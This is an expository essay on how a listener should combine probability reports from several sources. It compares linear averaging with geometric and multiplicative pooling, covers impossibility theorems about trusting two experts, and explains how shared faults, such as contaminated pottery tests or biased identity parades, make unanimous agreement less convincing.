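When two weather forecasters put the chance of rain at 10% and 30%, most listeners settle on a number in between. On one view, a combined probability should always behave like this. Zhang, in *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement*, calls this rule Compromise and states it for any number of experts. The listener's credence must lie within the range of the experts' credences, and it may equal the highest or lowest of them only if all the experts agree.

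The usual way to follow the rule is linear pooling, a weighted average of the sources' probabilities. Hill (2023), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, calls it "doubtless the most popular proposal" in economics, statistics, psychology and risk analysis. Part of its appeal is that the listener can use it without a prior or a view about how far the sources' evidence overlaps.

### Two kinds of average

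If the sources report p₁ to pₙ, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are positive and add up to one, linear pooling gives

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds:

p/(1−p) = (p₁/(1−p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ/(1−pₙ))^wₙ.

Geometric pooling, with weights that sum to one, averages the log-odds of the reports and converts the average back to a probability. Log-odds rise with probability, so on a yes-or-no question the result lies between the lowest and highest report, as it does with a linear average. Multiplicative pooling gives every report a weight of one, which adds the log-odds instead of averaging them, so its result can fall outside that range.

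The two averages are nearly equal for moderate probabilities. Reports of 40% and 70% give 55.0% by linear pooling and 55.5% by the geometric mean of the odds. The averages differ more near 0% and 100%. For example, reports of 1% and 10% give 5.5% by linear pooling and 3.2% by the geometric mean.

### If one source is right and nobody knows which

Mennen's forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case where linear pooling is exactly right. One expert gives calibrated probabilities that take in all the available information. The other experts add nothing useful, and the listener can't tell who the good one is, even after seeing the reports. The probability of the event is then the average of the reports, each weighted by the chance that its expert is the good one.

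In 1,000 hypothetical cases with reports of 1% and 10%, the expert who says 1% is the good one in 500, and the event happens in 5 of those. The expert who says 10% is the good one in the other 500, and the event happens in 50 of those. The event therefore happens in 55 of the 1,000 cases, or 5.5%, so the geometric mean of 3.2% is too low.

The condition that the reports don't reveal the good expert is hard to meet. A commenter on the post imagines forecasters who all watch the same stream of news but stop at different, unknown times. Whoever stopped last knows everything the others know, so the listener should ideally copy that person. News tends to push forecasts away from their starting point of 50%, so an extreme forecast probably comes from someone who stopped late. The geometric mean gives extreme forecasts more influence than linear pooling does, and it performed better in the commenter's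 simulations across a wide range of settings.

But an extreme probability isn't always a sign of knowledge. In Mennen's counterexample, two experts forecast the next 20 flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert claims to know something remarkable about the coin, even though the first expert's probability for that sequence is more extreme.

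The choice between the averages also depends on the kind of errors the sources make. Suppose the right odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and errors multiply or divide each forecaster's odds by 9 with equal chance. With many forecasters, about half report 0.99 and the rest report 0.5. The geometric mean of the odds recovers 0.9, while linear pooling gives 0.74. Mennen points out that neither average can correct a single report of this kind, because the average of one number is that number.

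### Agreement and wild reports

If every source reports the same number, both averages equal that number. According to Hill, linear pooling is based on preserving consensus in this way, but some consensus doesn't deserve to be preserved. In Hill's example, Laura and Ray sit on a central bank committee that is considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labour market specialist, thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the rise will do little harm to the labour market and a 0.1 chance that it will do little harm to real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, has the two figures the other way round. Each therefore gives a 0.09 chance of little harm to both sectors.

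Every weighted average of Laura's and Ray's judgements is 0.09, even though they reach that number for opposite reasons. If the committee trusted each of them on their own speciality and treated the two effects as independent, the answer would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) proposes a rule that also takes account of how confident each expert is in each judgement. According to Hill, the rule includes linear pooling as a special case but avoids the errors that such accidental agreement can cause.

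Linear pooling also limits the damage one unreliable source can do. With ten equally weighted sources, a change in one report moves the average by at most 10 percentage points. If nine sources say 50% and the tenth says one in a trillion, linear pooling gives 45%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 6%, because log-odds have no lower limit.

### Why the sources differ

In *Characterizing and Aggregating Agent Estimates*, Parunak, Brueckner and colleagues argue that whether to stay within the range of the estimates depends on where the estimates come from. They work with the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the estimates, which on a yes-or-no question is the range from the lowest estimate to the highest.

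They call an estimate "generated" if the source gets it by measuring the world with some error, as a thermometer does. In their model, an event happens if some quantity plus a later random shock exceeds a threshold. Each source takes a reading of the quantity and reports how probable the event would be if that reading were exact. The best combined forecast is the probability that follows from the average reading. Since the average lies between the lowest and highest readings, the combined forecast lies between the lowest and highest forecasts from the sources. In one example, the sources report 1/2 and 1/4, and the best answer is 1/3, slightly below the 3/8 that linear pooling gives.

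This result depends on the sources ignoring their own errors. Suppose ten thermometers each read 1°C above freezing, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2°C, and nobody knows anything else about the temperature. Someone who saw one thermometer and allowed for its error would be 69% sure that the temperature was above freezing, but someone who saw all ten should be 94% sure, which is outside the range of the single-thermometer judgements. Averaging works in the model because the remaining uncertainty comes from the later shock, and extra readings don't reduce that uncertainty.

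The other kind of estimate, which Parunak and colleagues call "interpreted", comes from a source that looks at some features of the case and works out what they imply. Suppose a project has five features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and succeeds if at least three are present. Three sources check one feature each. Two find theirs present and report an 11/16 chance of success, and one finds it absent and reports 5/16. Linear pooling gives 9/16, but someone who knew all three findings would put the chance at 3/4, because the project fails only if both unchecked features are absent.

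### Averages that no source supports

Staying within the range doesn't guarantee that any source supports the result, as the example of the two inspectors of the trick coin showed. An average can even lead to an action that no source recommends. Suppose two doctors put the chance of an infection at 0.1 and 0.9, so that both kinds of average give 0.5, and a further test is worth doing only when the chance is between 0.2 and 0.8. Each doctor would skip the test, but a listener who thinks that one of them is right and can't tell which should order it.

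A reply to Mennen's post gives another case in which the average is badly wrong. Nine people say that a lottery ticket with random numbers has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. Linear pooling gives about 1 in 100, a million times what the nine believe. If the prize is $10 million, the average makes a ticket worth about $100,000, when it is worth ten cents. The geometric mean gives about 1 in 20 million, which is much closer.

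Limiting a wild report's effect on the average to 10 percentage points is therefore less reassuring than it looked, because a shift that may matter little when the other sources report 50% matters a great deal when they report almost zero.

Another commenter describes a case with the same ten numbers in which the tenth person is right. The question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people consider only the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here linear pooling gives an estimate ten times too low, and the geometric mean gives one about two million times too low. The listener can't tell from the numbers alone which case they are in.

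### Why a listener can't trust each source fully and average them

The main objection to averaging comes from Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*. They define an expert as someone whose credence the listener would adopt on hearing it alone. A listener who regards two people as experts in this sense can consistently plan to average their credences on hearing both only if the listener is certain that the two credences will never differ.

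The hidden coin shows where the conflict comes from. One observer reports 0.60 for heads, and the listener adopts it. The next observer will then report 0.60 with probability 0.52 and 0.40 with probability 0.48. A listener who plans to average the reports will move to 0.60 or 0.50, for an expected credence of 0.52 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.55. But a credence has to equal the probability-weighted average of the credences that could follow the next report. Otherwise the listener expects that report to raise or lower the credence on average, and should have changed it already. So the plan to average requires a credence of 0.55 after the first report, which contradicts the 0.60. Under Bayes' rule, a second report of 0.60 leads to 0.69 and a report of 0.40 leads to 0.50, and the weighted average of these is 0.60.

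Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, gives a short general proof. Let Q and R be the two reports, which the listener hasn't heard yet. Hearing Q alone must leave the listener at Q, and hearing both must leave them at (Q+R)/2. So

Q = (Q + E[R|Q])/2, and therefore E[R|Q] = Q,

where E[R|Q] is the value of R that the listener expects on average after hearing Q. Swapping the sources gives E[Q|R] = R. Multiplying E[R|Q] = Q by Q and averaging gives E[QR] = E[Q²], and in the same way E[Q|R] = R gives E[QR] = E[R²]. Then

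E[(Q−R)²] = E[Q²] − 2E[QR] + E[R²] = 0.

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if Q and R are equal with probability 1. The same holds for any fixed positive weights that add to 1.

Zhang extends the result to any finite number of experts and to every rule that satisfies Compromise, including the geometric mean of the odds. Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, give an elementary proof for two sources with finitely many possible reports. Suppose there are two forecasters, Al and Bert. When Al says 0.6, Bert might say 0.4, which would pull the listener below 0.6. For Al's 0.6 to deserve full trust by itself, Bert must sometimes respond with a number higher than 0.6, such as 0.7. For Bert's 0.7 to deserve full trust, Al must sometimes say something higher still. This continues without end, so there is no highest report, but a finite list of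 possible reports must have one.

Changing the weights to suit each pair of reports doesn't solve the problem. In Gallow's example, a friend remembers that Al and Bert both gave a forecast of 1/3, but not whether either was forecasting rain or dry weather. Each forecast for rain is therefore 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose the listener respects unanimity, and Al says 2/3. If Bert agrees, the listener's credence is 2/3. Trusting Al means that it is also 2/3 before Bert speaks, so it must still be 2/3 if Bert says 1/3. But by the same reasoning, trusting Bert makes it 1/3 in that case. Respecting unanimity therefore conflicts with trusting both forecasters here, whatever the weights are.

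Gallow concludes that the listener should give up full trust in at least one of the forecasters. The listener could rank them and always follow the better one, or discount both. In Gallow's example, a lone forecast of 2/3 raises the listener's credence from 1/2 to only 7/12, and a matching forecast from the other forecaster then raises it to 2/3.

### An escape that leaves the range

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found conditions under which geometric pooling agrees with Bayes' rule even though the sources differ. The sources must start from the same prior, and each must report a probability for every possible state of the world instead of answering one yes-or-no question. Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each state and rescales the results to sum to one.

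In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg use the example of a coin tossed twice. One source sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails.

| Sequence | Shared prior | Source who saw the first toss | Source who saw the second toss | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
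| Tails, heads | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The sources have together seen both tosses, so the sequence must be heads, tails. Geometric pooling gives this result because it eliminates any sequence to which either source assigns zero probability. Linear pooling keeps two other sequences, each of which one source has ruled out.

This doesn't help someone who wants to stay within the range, because both sources give the right sequence a probability of 1/3 and the combined probability is 1. If the sources reported only on a single yes-or-no question, the geometric mean would stay between their reports and the impossibility result would apply again. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that several other rules pass the same test. They also note that reports this detailed usually reveal the evidence itself, so the listener could ask for it instead.

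### What a defender of averaging can reply

A defender can accept the theorem and give up a little trust in the sources. Wroński and Gyenis construct a case in which two sources differ only 4% of the time. A listener who averages them can adopt one source's lone reports exactly and the other's to within 0.002. The listener must give up more trust when the sources often differ. In another of their examples, one source always says 0.2 or 0.8 and the other always says 0.4 or 0.6. The listener adopts the more moderate source's lone reports, but treats a lone 0.2 from the other source as 1/3.

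Multiplication can also conflict with trusting the sources when it ignores the prior. If Al only ever says 0.7 or 0.8 and Bert only 0.6 or 0.9, multiplying gives at least 0.86 whenever Al says 0.8. A listener who plans to multiply can't take Al's 0.8 at face value, though one who averages can. Anyone who trusts Al's forecasts must have a prior between 0.7 and 0.8, and plain multiplication counts that prior twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg divide out the extra copy, which lets the listener trust both sources if their evidence is conditionally independent.

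A stronger reply is that averaging is nearly right when each source already has plenty of evidence. Dawid and colleagues show that a linear formula can be exactly right if it gives the prior a negative weight, to correct for the prior's presence in both reports. For the two experts who each saw a different toss of a coin with unknown bias, the right formula is

p = ¾ × first report + ¾ × second report − ½ × prior.

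Two reports of 2/3 and a prior of 1/2 give 3/4, the correct answer found earlier. If each expert has seen 100 tosses, the weights on the reports fall to 0.505 and the weight on the prior shrinks to −0.01. Suppose both experts saw 70 heads. Each gives the next toss a 0.696 chance of heads, and the correct combined answer is 0.698, barely outside the range of their reports. The statistician Robert Winkler argued similarly, in the published discussion of the 1995 paper, that a listener's vague prior hardly matters compared with the knowledge of real experts. Dawid and Mortera replied that the formula still needs a constant term, which is true, but the term makes almost no difference with samples this large.

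The hidden coin is different because it has already been tossed, and each observer has had only a poor glimpse of the result. More glimpses could settle how it landed, but the next toss of a coin stays uncertain however many past tosses have been observed.

Other discussants doubted that experts in the paper's sense exist. Simon French, another statistician, gave the example of a Keynesian's and a monetarist's economic forecasts. A listener may want to average the two but not to adopt either alone. Mennen's argument for averaging fits this reply, because a listener who knows that only one of two sources is any good shouldn't fully trust a lone report. With a prior of 0.5, a lone report of 0.9 has an even chance of coming from the good source, so it justifies a probability of 0.7. If the other source also says 0.9, the good one must have said 0.9, so the average of 0.9 is exactly right.

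Dawid and Mortera answered French by converting each report into the credence it would justify alone, then applying their theory to the converted numbers. In this example, the two reports of 0.9 become 0.7 each, and together they still justify 0.9. This equals the average of the original reports, so it stays within their range, but it is higher than the credence either report would justify alone.

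## The case for adding up the evidence

A doctor works out the dose of a drug for a patient and is 97% sure of the answer. An equally qualified colleague works it out independently and is 96% sure of the same dose. The first doctor should now be more than 97% sure, but averaging the two figures would give only 96.5%. The case comes from the philosopher David Christensen, and Easwaran and colleagues use it to argue that a good rule for combining credences must allow synergy.

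Their general argument needs only one assumption. Suppose two friends watch a horse race and, before they talk, each is 80% sure that Horse A won. The assumption is that one friend believes the other would be more likely to report 80% if Horse A won than if it lost. By Bayes' rule, hearing that report must then raise the first friend's confidence, whatever it was before. Similarly, the colleague's 96% is lower than 97% but is still evidence for the dose, because a competent doctor is rarely that sure of a wrong dose.

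### From Bayes' rule to multiplication

To work out how far to move, a listener needs to know how likely each possible report is if the statement is true and if it is false. Easwaran and colleagues start by assuming that the probability of a source reporting credence q is proportional to q if the statement is true and to 1−q if it is false. For a source who rounds to the nearest tenth, the probability of a report of 0.8 is then 8/55 if the statement is true and 2/55 if it is false. (Dividing by 55, the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, makes the probabilities add up to one.) The report is four times as likely if the statement is true, which is the same as the ratio 0.8/0.2.

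If the listener's own credence is p, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = p/(1−p) × q/(1−q).

Converting these odds back to a probability gives

new credence = pq / (pq + (1−p)(1−q)).

This is multiplicative pooling for a yes-or-no question. Easwaran and colleagues call it upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", and trace the formula to the logician George Boole's 1857 article on testimony. With more sources, the listener multiplies by the odds of each one, if their reports are conditionally independent.

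For the horse race, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16, so each friend should be 94% sure that Horse A won. The doctors' odds are about 32 and 24. Their product is 776, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 780 that the dose is wrong.

When sources disagree, the more confident one has more influence. Credences of 0.4 and 0.9 combine to 0.86, above their average of 0.65. A report of 0.5 changes nothing because its odds are 1.

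The assumption about the reports requires only that the ratio of the two probabilities equal q/(1−q), which means the source has to be calibrated on questions where the two answers are equally likely beforehand. It doesn't restrict how often the source gives a particular report, because that frequency affects both probabilities equally and cancels out of their ratio. A cautious source can therefore say something close to 50% almost every time.

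Pettigrew and Weisberg still find the original assumption "somewhat mysterious", and ask when a listener would have reason to make it. They show that it holds if the source started at even odds and used Bayes' rule to update on evidence independent of the listener's. The source's odds then measure the strength of that evidence, so multiplying the listener's odds by the source's has the same effect as showing the listener the evidence.

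Sources can look at the same evidence and still count as independent. Easwaran and colleagues discuss friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They all see the same total, which fixes the right answer, so they can make mistakes only in their arithmetic. Multiplication works if those mistakes are independent. The same is true of two doctors who calculate a dose from the same chart, as long as the chart is correct.

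### Dividing out a shared prior

If the sources share a prior other than 50%, every report already includes it, so the listener has to divide out the extra copies. For two sources,

combined odds = (first odds × second odds) / prior odds.

To combine n reports, the listener multiplies their odds and divides by the prior odds n−1 times. Two reports of 25% can therefore justify either 10% or 50%, depending on the prior. Each report has odds of 1/3, so their product is 1/9. If the prior is 50%, its odds are 1, and dividing by 1 leaves 1/9, or 10%. If the prior is 10%, its odds are 1/9, and dividing by 1/9 gives odds of 1, or 50%.

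Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a day at the beach in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. If two friends look into Saturday's weather separately and both report 80%, neither has found evidence that changes the usual odds. The combined probability should stay at 80%, but plain multiplication gives 94%. If both report 70%, each has found some evidence against sunshine, and the combined probability is only 58%.

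The prior matters for the horse race too, because the answer of 94% assumes that Horse A had an even chance of winning. In a field of ten equally matched horses, its prior odds were 1/9. Each friend must have seen strong evidence to go from 10% to 80%, so their two reports together give odds of 16 ÷ (1/9) = 144, or 99.3%.

The same correction works when one source is habitually optimistic. If a basketball fan tends to give the home team a 60% chance when the evidence is neutral, a listener can treat 60% as the fan's starting point and divide the fan's stated odds by the odds for 60%.

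A listener may not know a source's prior, but Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that people often reveal it by saying what they used to think. Suppose a friend says their credence has risen from 20% to 50%. The friend's odds have gone from 1/4 to 1, so the new evidence multiplied them by 4. A listener at 30% who has none of this evidence can multiply their own odds by 4 and move to 63%.

If the source's prior remains unknown, plain multiplication mixes it with the listener's. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be desirable when the source's prior reflects some insight that the listener lacks. But they accept that a listener who doesn't respect that prior shouldn't want it mixed in.

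### Why the order of the reports should not matter

Multiplication gives the same answer whatever order the reports arrive in, but repeated averaging doesn't. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.3 meets one person at 0.5 and another at 0.8. Averaging after each meeting gives 0.60 if the person at 0.8 comes last and 0.53 if that person comes first. Multiplication gives 0.63 either way. A listener who averages can avoid this problem by remembering how many people have contributed and weighting each new report accordingly.

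That fix is harder to apply when the reports concern different but linked questions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, consider a newspaper reader who gives one candidate a 40% chance of winning a seat and another a 50% chance of winning a different seat. The reader thinks the second candidate has a 75% chance if the first wins and a 33% chance if the first loses. One columnist gives the first candidate an 80% chance, and another gives the second candidate 60%.

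After each column, the reader combines the columnist's figure with their own credence that the candidate will win. They then update their credence that the other candidate will win, without changing how likely they think that is if the column's candidate wins or if that candidate loses. If the reader combines figures by averaging, the second candidate's chance ends at 59% or 63%, depending on which column they read first. If they combine by multiplying, it ends at 72% in either order.

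Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant here while meeting four conditions:

- If one report is 50%, raising the other raises the result.
- Two reports of 50% give 50%.
- The result never jumps suddenly as a report changes gradually.
- Swapping the two reports makes no difference.

The second condition is a stronger assumption than it seems, because it makes 50% the neutral report. If two sources share a prior of 10% and independent evidence takes each of them to 50%, the combined answer should be 90%. The theorem therefore supports plain multiplication only when the prior is even. Dividing out a different prior also makes the order irrelevant, but it violates the second condition. Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that multiplication is always best, and the fourth condition limits their argument to people who are equally competent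 and well informed.

### A coin of unknown bias

Adding up evidence can also lead to a value that every source considers unlikely. In an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, two people want to know a coin's chance of landing heads. Both start with a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Each then flips the coin 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15.

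Since the bias can take any value, each person's opinion is a curve. Its height at a particular value, called the density, shows how plausible that value is. The uniform prior has a height of 1 everywhere. After h heads in 20 flips, the height at bias x is

21 × C(20,h) × x^h × (1−x)^(20−h).

At x = 0.5, a fair coin, this is about 0.31 for both people. Each has therefore found evidence against a fair coin. But together they have seen 20 heads in 40 flips, and the curve for all 40 flips,

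41 × C(40,20) × x^20 × (1−x)^20,

has a height of about 5.1 at 0.5. Each person alone gives a probability of 9% that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6, down from 20% at the start. Someone who had seen all the flips would put it at 81%.

Multiplying the two people's curves, then rescaling the result so that the area under it is 1, gives exactly the curve for all 40 flips. The two people can therefore combine their evidence without telling each other how many heads they saw. Linear pooling gives a very different result:

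| Bias | After 5 heads in 20 | After 15 heads in 20 | Linear pooling | Multiplicative pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.2 | 0.00007 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.00007 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.02 |

A fair coin does well in the last column because neither person's flips rule it out. Five heads in 20 flips is evidence against a bias of 0.5, but overwhelming evidence against 0.75. Fifteen heads is likewise much stronger evidence against 0.25 than against 0.5. Linear pooling keeps both humps, as if one person's flips were informative and the other's were worthless.

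But results this far apart would be surprising from a single coin, so a listener should wonder whether both people flipped the same one. If two people each flip a fair coin 20 times, their numbers of heads differ by ten or more only about once in 450 attempts. In a standard test, the gap between the two shares of heads, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, is about 3.2 times the typical size of chance differences, 0.158 (z = 3.2).

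The rescaling step shows how seriously to take that doubt. The area under the product of the two curves is only 0.019, so the listener has to multiply the product by about 53 to bring the area up to 1. The results are also about 53 times as likely if the two people flipped different coins, each with its own bias drawn from the uniform prior, as if both flipped the same coin. A listener who initially put the chance of a mix-up at 1% should now put it at 35%, and one who started at 10% should now put it at 86%.

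If there were two coins, the two-humped curve would be the right opinion about a coin picked at random from the pair. The case for a fair coin therefore depends on assuming there is only one coin, which Pettigrew and Weisberg make part of the example. Multiplying the curves can't test that assumption, because rescaling removes the evidence of how badly the two opinions conflict.

### Judging a fact and estimating a chance

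Suppose instead that each person saw 15 heads in 20 flips and reports only a probability that the next flip will land heads. Starting from a uniform prior, each reports 16/22, or 0.727. Together they have seen 30 heads in 40 flips, so the right answer is 31/42, or 0.738. Multiplication gives 0.877, which is far too high.

For this kind of report, Pettigrew and Weisberg give an adjusted form of averaging. If each person has seen n flips, the right probability for the next toss is

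(n+2)/(n+1) × average of the two reports − 1/(2(n+1)).

This generalizes the correction that turned two reports of 2/3 into 3/4 when each expert had seen only one toss. With n = 20, the right probability is 1.048 times the average, minus 0.024, which is already close to the average.

Multiplication fails here, as it did for those two experts, because the reports aren't independent given the result of the next toss.

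The same flips can justify a much larger change on another question, whether the coin favours heads. After 15 heads in 20 flips, each person is 98.7% sure that it does. Given all 40 flips, they should be 99.93% sure, which raises the odds from about 74:1 to about 1,400:1. The answer is already fixed, so enough flips could settle the question.

To combine estimates of a chance, Easwaran and colleagues apply their rule to the fact that the chance depends on. Suppose two people draw a coin from an urn of fair coins and coins with a 2/3 chance of heads. They have independent evidence about which kind they drew, and both put the chance of heads on tomorrow's toss at 0.6. Applying the multiplication rule directly to these reports gives 0.69, which can't be right because no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 2/3.

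A report of 0.6 for heads means the person is 60% sure that the coin is one of the biased ones. Multiplication is appropriate for those credences, and it raises them to 69%. The chance of heads is then 0.69 × 2/3 + 0.31 × 1/2 = 0.615. The paper gives 0.63, which appears to be an arithmetic slip. More people with the same opinion would push the answer towards 2/3 but never past it.

So a listener who hears two reports of 0.6 needs to know what the number describes. If it is a credence about a settled fact, such as how a hidden coin landed, independent reports can add up to near certainty. If it is an estimate of a chance and each source already has plenty of evidence, the answer should stay close to the average. Many forecasts combine the two. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance may be unsure both how people now intend to vote, which more polls could help settle, and how many will change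 their minds, which today's polls can't show.

Estimates of ordinary quantities give a further, though limited, reason to average. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three people at a county fair who guess that a prize marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, when it weighs 91. The average guess, 95.7, has a squared error of 21.8, while the individual guesses have an average squared error of 31.3. Whenever guesses differ, their average has a smaller squared error than the individual guesses have on average, and no other rule can guarantee this. But the average may not be the best estimate. All three guesses here were too high, so any answer from 87 to 93 kilograms would have been closer than the average.

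### Where multiplication goes wrong

Easwaran and colleagues present upco as a shortcut for a listener who wants to learn from other people's credences, and they don't claim that it always gives reasonable results. They distinguish learning from others from summarising what a group thinks. For summaries, Elkin and Pettigrew offer an argument for averaging. If a group's stated credences aren't a weighted average of its members' credences, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. For example, before the two friends at the horse race talk, both would expect 80% to be more accurate than 94%.

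This doesn't count against 94% as the answer for someone who has heard both friends, because each friend prefers 80% only for lack of knowing what the other saw. Once they have talked, both should prefer 94%. Elkin and Pettigrew accept that their argument matters less when one person is forming an opinion that the others don't have to endorse.

A practical difficulty is that the result depends on how the listener divides up the possibilities. Suppose two people each give one outcome a probability of 1/3. If the listener considers only whether that outcome will happen, multiplication lowers its probability to 0.20. If the listener instead considers three outcomes, and both people give the second 1/2 and the third 1/6, the result is 0.29. If one of them swaps those two probabilities, the result is 0.40.

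Easwaran and colleagues have no general method for choosing the list of outcomes, but they identify one case in which a shorter list is better. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. A hiker who hears Putnam's opinion about a distant tree should therefore use it only to judge whether the tree is deciduous or a conifer, and rely on their own opinion about the exact species.

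The rule also gives no answer when one source is certain that a statement is true and another is certain that it is false, because the formula becomes 0/0. A listener can give an expert more weight by raising the expert's odds to a power, but the listener can then become much more confident than the expert, as if the expert had underrated their own evidence. For example, a listener at 50% who counts an expert's 80% as two independent reports moves to 94%. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether weights can avoid this.

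They also leave open how to handle correlated sources in general. Suppose two people at 60% compare notes and both move to 69%. If a third person at 80% then multiplies in both new figures, the result is 95%, because each original opinion counts twice. Giving each new figure a weight of one half lowers the result to 90%, which is correct if the original opinions were independent. The third person can make this correction only if they know that the other two have already talked.

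## The case for suspecting a shared fault

A listener who multiplies the odds of each report becomes more confident every time another source agrees. But the agreement is also evidence about the sources. If 20 observers each name the hidden coin correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they will all name the same side only about once in 27,000 flips. A listener who hears 20 reports of heads should consider other explanations, such as a misleading reflection that all the observers saw. If the observers shared a fault like this, their reports carry little information about the coin.

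Results can be too close together, and then more agreement can lower the probability that the sources are right. The two people who each flipped a coin 20 times raised the opposite worry, because their results were so far apart that they may have had different coins.

### A Roman pot that tests positive too often

Gunn and colleagues imagine archaeologists who dig up a Roman-era pot in Britain and want to know whether it was made in Britain or Italy, which they consider equally likely. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay. It is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones, and repeated tests of the same pot err independently. But 1% of pots, half of them British, are contaminated because their makers added the element during production. These pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made.

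After n tests that are all positive, Bayes' rule gives

odds of British origin = (0.99 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ).

Suppose there are 10,000 British pots and 10,000 Italian ones, with 100 contaminated pots in each group. About 1,664 uncontaminated British pots, 24 uncontaminated Italian pots and 59 contaminated pots from each country would test positive five times in a row. Of these 1,806 pots, 1,723 are British, or 95%. Only about 8 uncontaminated British pots, 12 contaminated pots from each country and almost certainly no uncontaminated Italian pots would test positive 20 times in a row. A pot with 20 positives in a row therefore has only a 62% probability of being British.

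| Positive tests in a row | British, ignoring contamination | British, allowing for it | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 95% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 90% | 20% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 62% | 75% |
| 30 | over 99.9999% | 51% | 97% |

The first few positives mainly rule out uncontaminated Italian pots. After five, most of the remaining Italian pots are contaminated, and further positives are less effective at ruling those out. Each further positive rules out 30% of the uncontaminated British pots but only 10% of the contaminated ones, so the probability of British origin falls towards 50%.

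Mixed results can therefore be more convincing than unanimous ones. If 14 of the 20 tests are positive, which is what an uncontaminated British pot would produce on average, the probability of British origin is 99.8%. If all 20 are positive, the probability is 62%, and a single negative result would raise it to 78%.

### Witnesses, judges and computers

Gunn and colleagues apply the same model to identity parades, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a row of people. Their error rates come from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime. Witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked someone. If those who picked chose at random from six people, a witness had a 13.3% chance of picking an innocent suspect.

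The model then includes a 1% chance that a parade is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. With an even prior, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls, so it never reaches 95%. If one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at 99.7% after five unanimous witnesses and falls to 97.7% after ten, which is lower than the 98.3% after three.

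The paper connects this to a rule in the Talmud about the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted guilty. Most capital cases had 23 judges and required at least 13 guilty votes to convict. Gunn and colleagues take error rates from a study of modern juries and assume that judges in a biased trial each vote guilty 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt is 59% after 23 guilty votes and 79% after 22. The Talmud itself explains the rule by saying that the court must wait a day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, so the rule may have had more to do with keeping cases open than with biased trials.

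In other cases, a shared fault limits how far more agreement can raise confidence, but the agreement doesn't lower it. Encryption software often needs to check that a large number is prime. One common method, the Rabin–Miller test, wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should cut the risk to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 1 in 4 trillion over a month. Running more rounds doesn't reduce that chance, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical risk.

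### When agreement should lower confidence

The statistician Andrew Gelman criticised the claim about identity parades in a blog post subtitled *When overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He suspected that the claim relied heavily on an assumption of independence, and objected that the paper contained no data on real identity parades. The witnesses' error rates came from an experiment, but the 1% rate of biased parades and the 90% identification rate in those parades were assumptions.

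Independence matters because it makes long runs of agreement very rare when nothing is wrong. If ten witnesses each have an independent 52% chance of recognising a guilty suspect, all ten will do so in about one parade in 700, so even a rare bias becomes a plausible explanation when all ten identify the suspect. But witnesses can also agree because the question is easy. One commenter on Gelman's post imagines 100 witnesses choosing between a blond suspect and a dark-haired one. If they all pick the blond one, they probably all saw blond hair.

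Long runs of agreement lower confidence only if a fault produces agreement more reliably than the truth does. Contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time, while uncontaminated British pots do so 70% of the time. If the test's error rate were 5% instead of 30%, uncontaminated British pots would test positive 95% of the time. The probability of British origin after 20 positives out of 20 would then be 99.7%, even with the same risk of contamination, and further positives would raise it.

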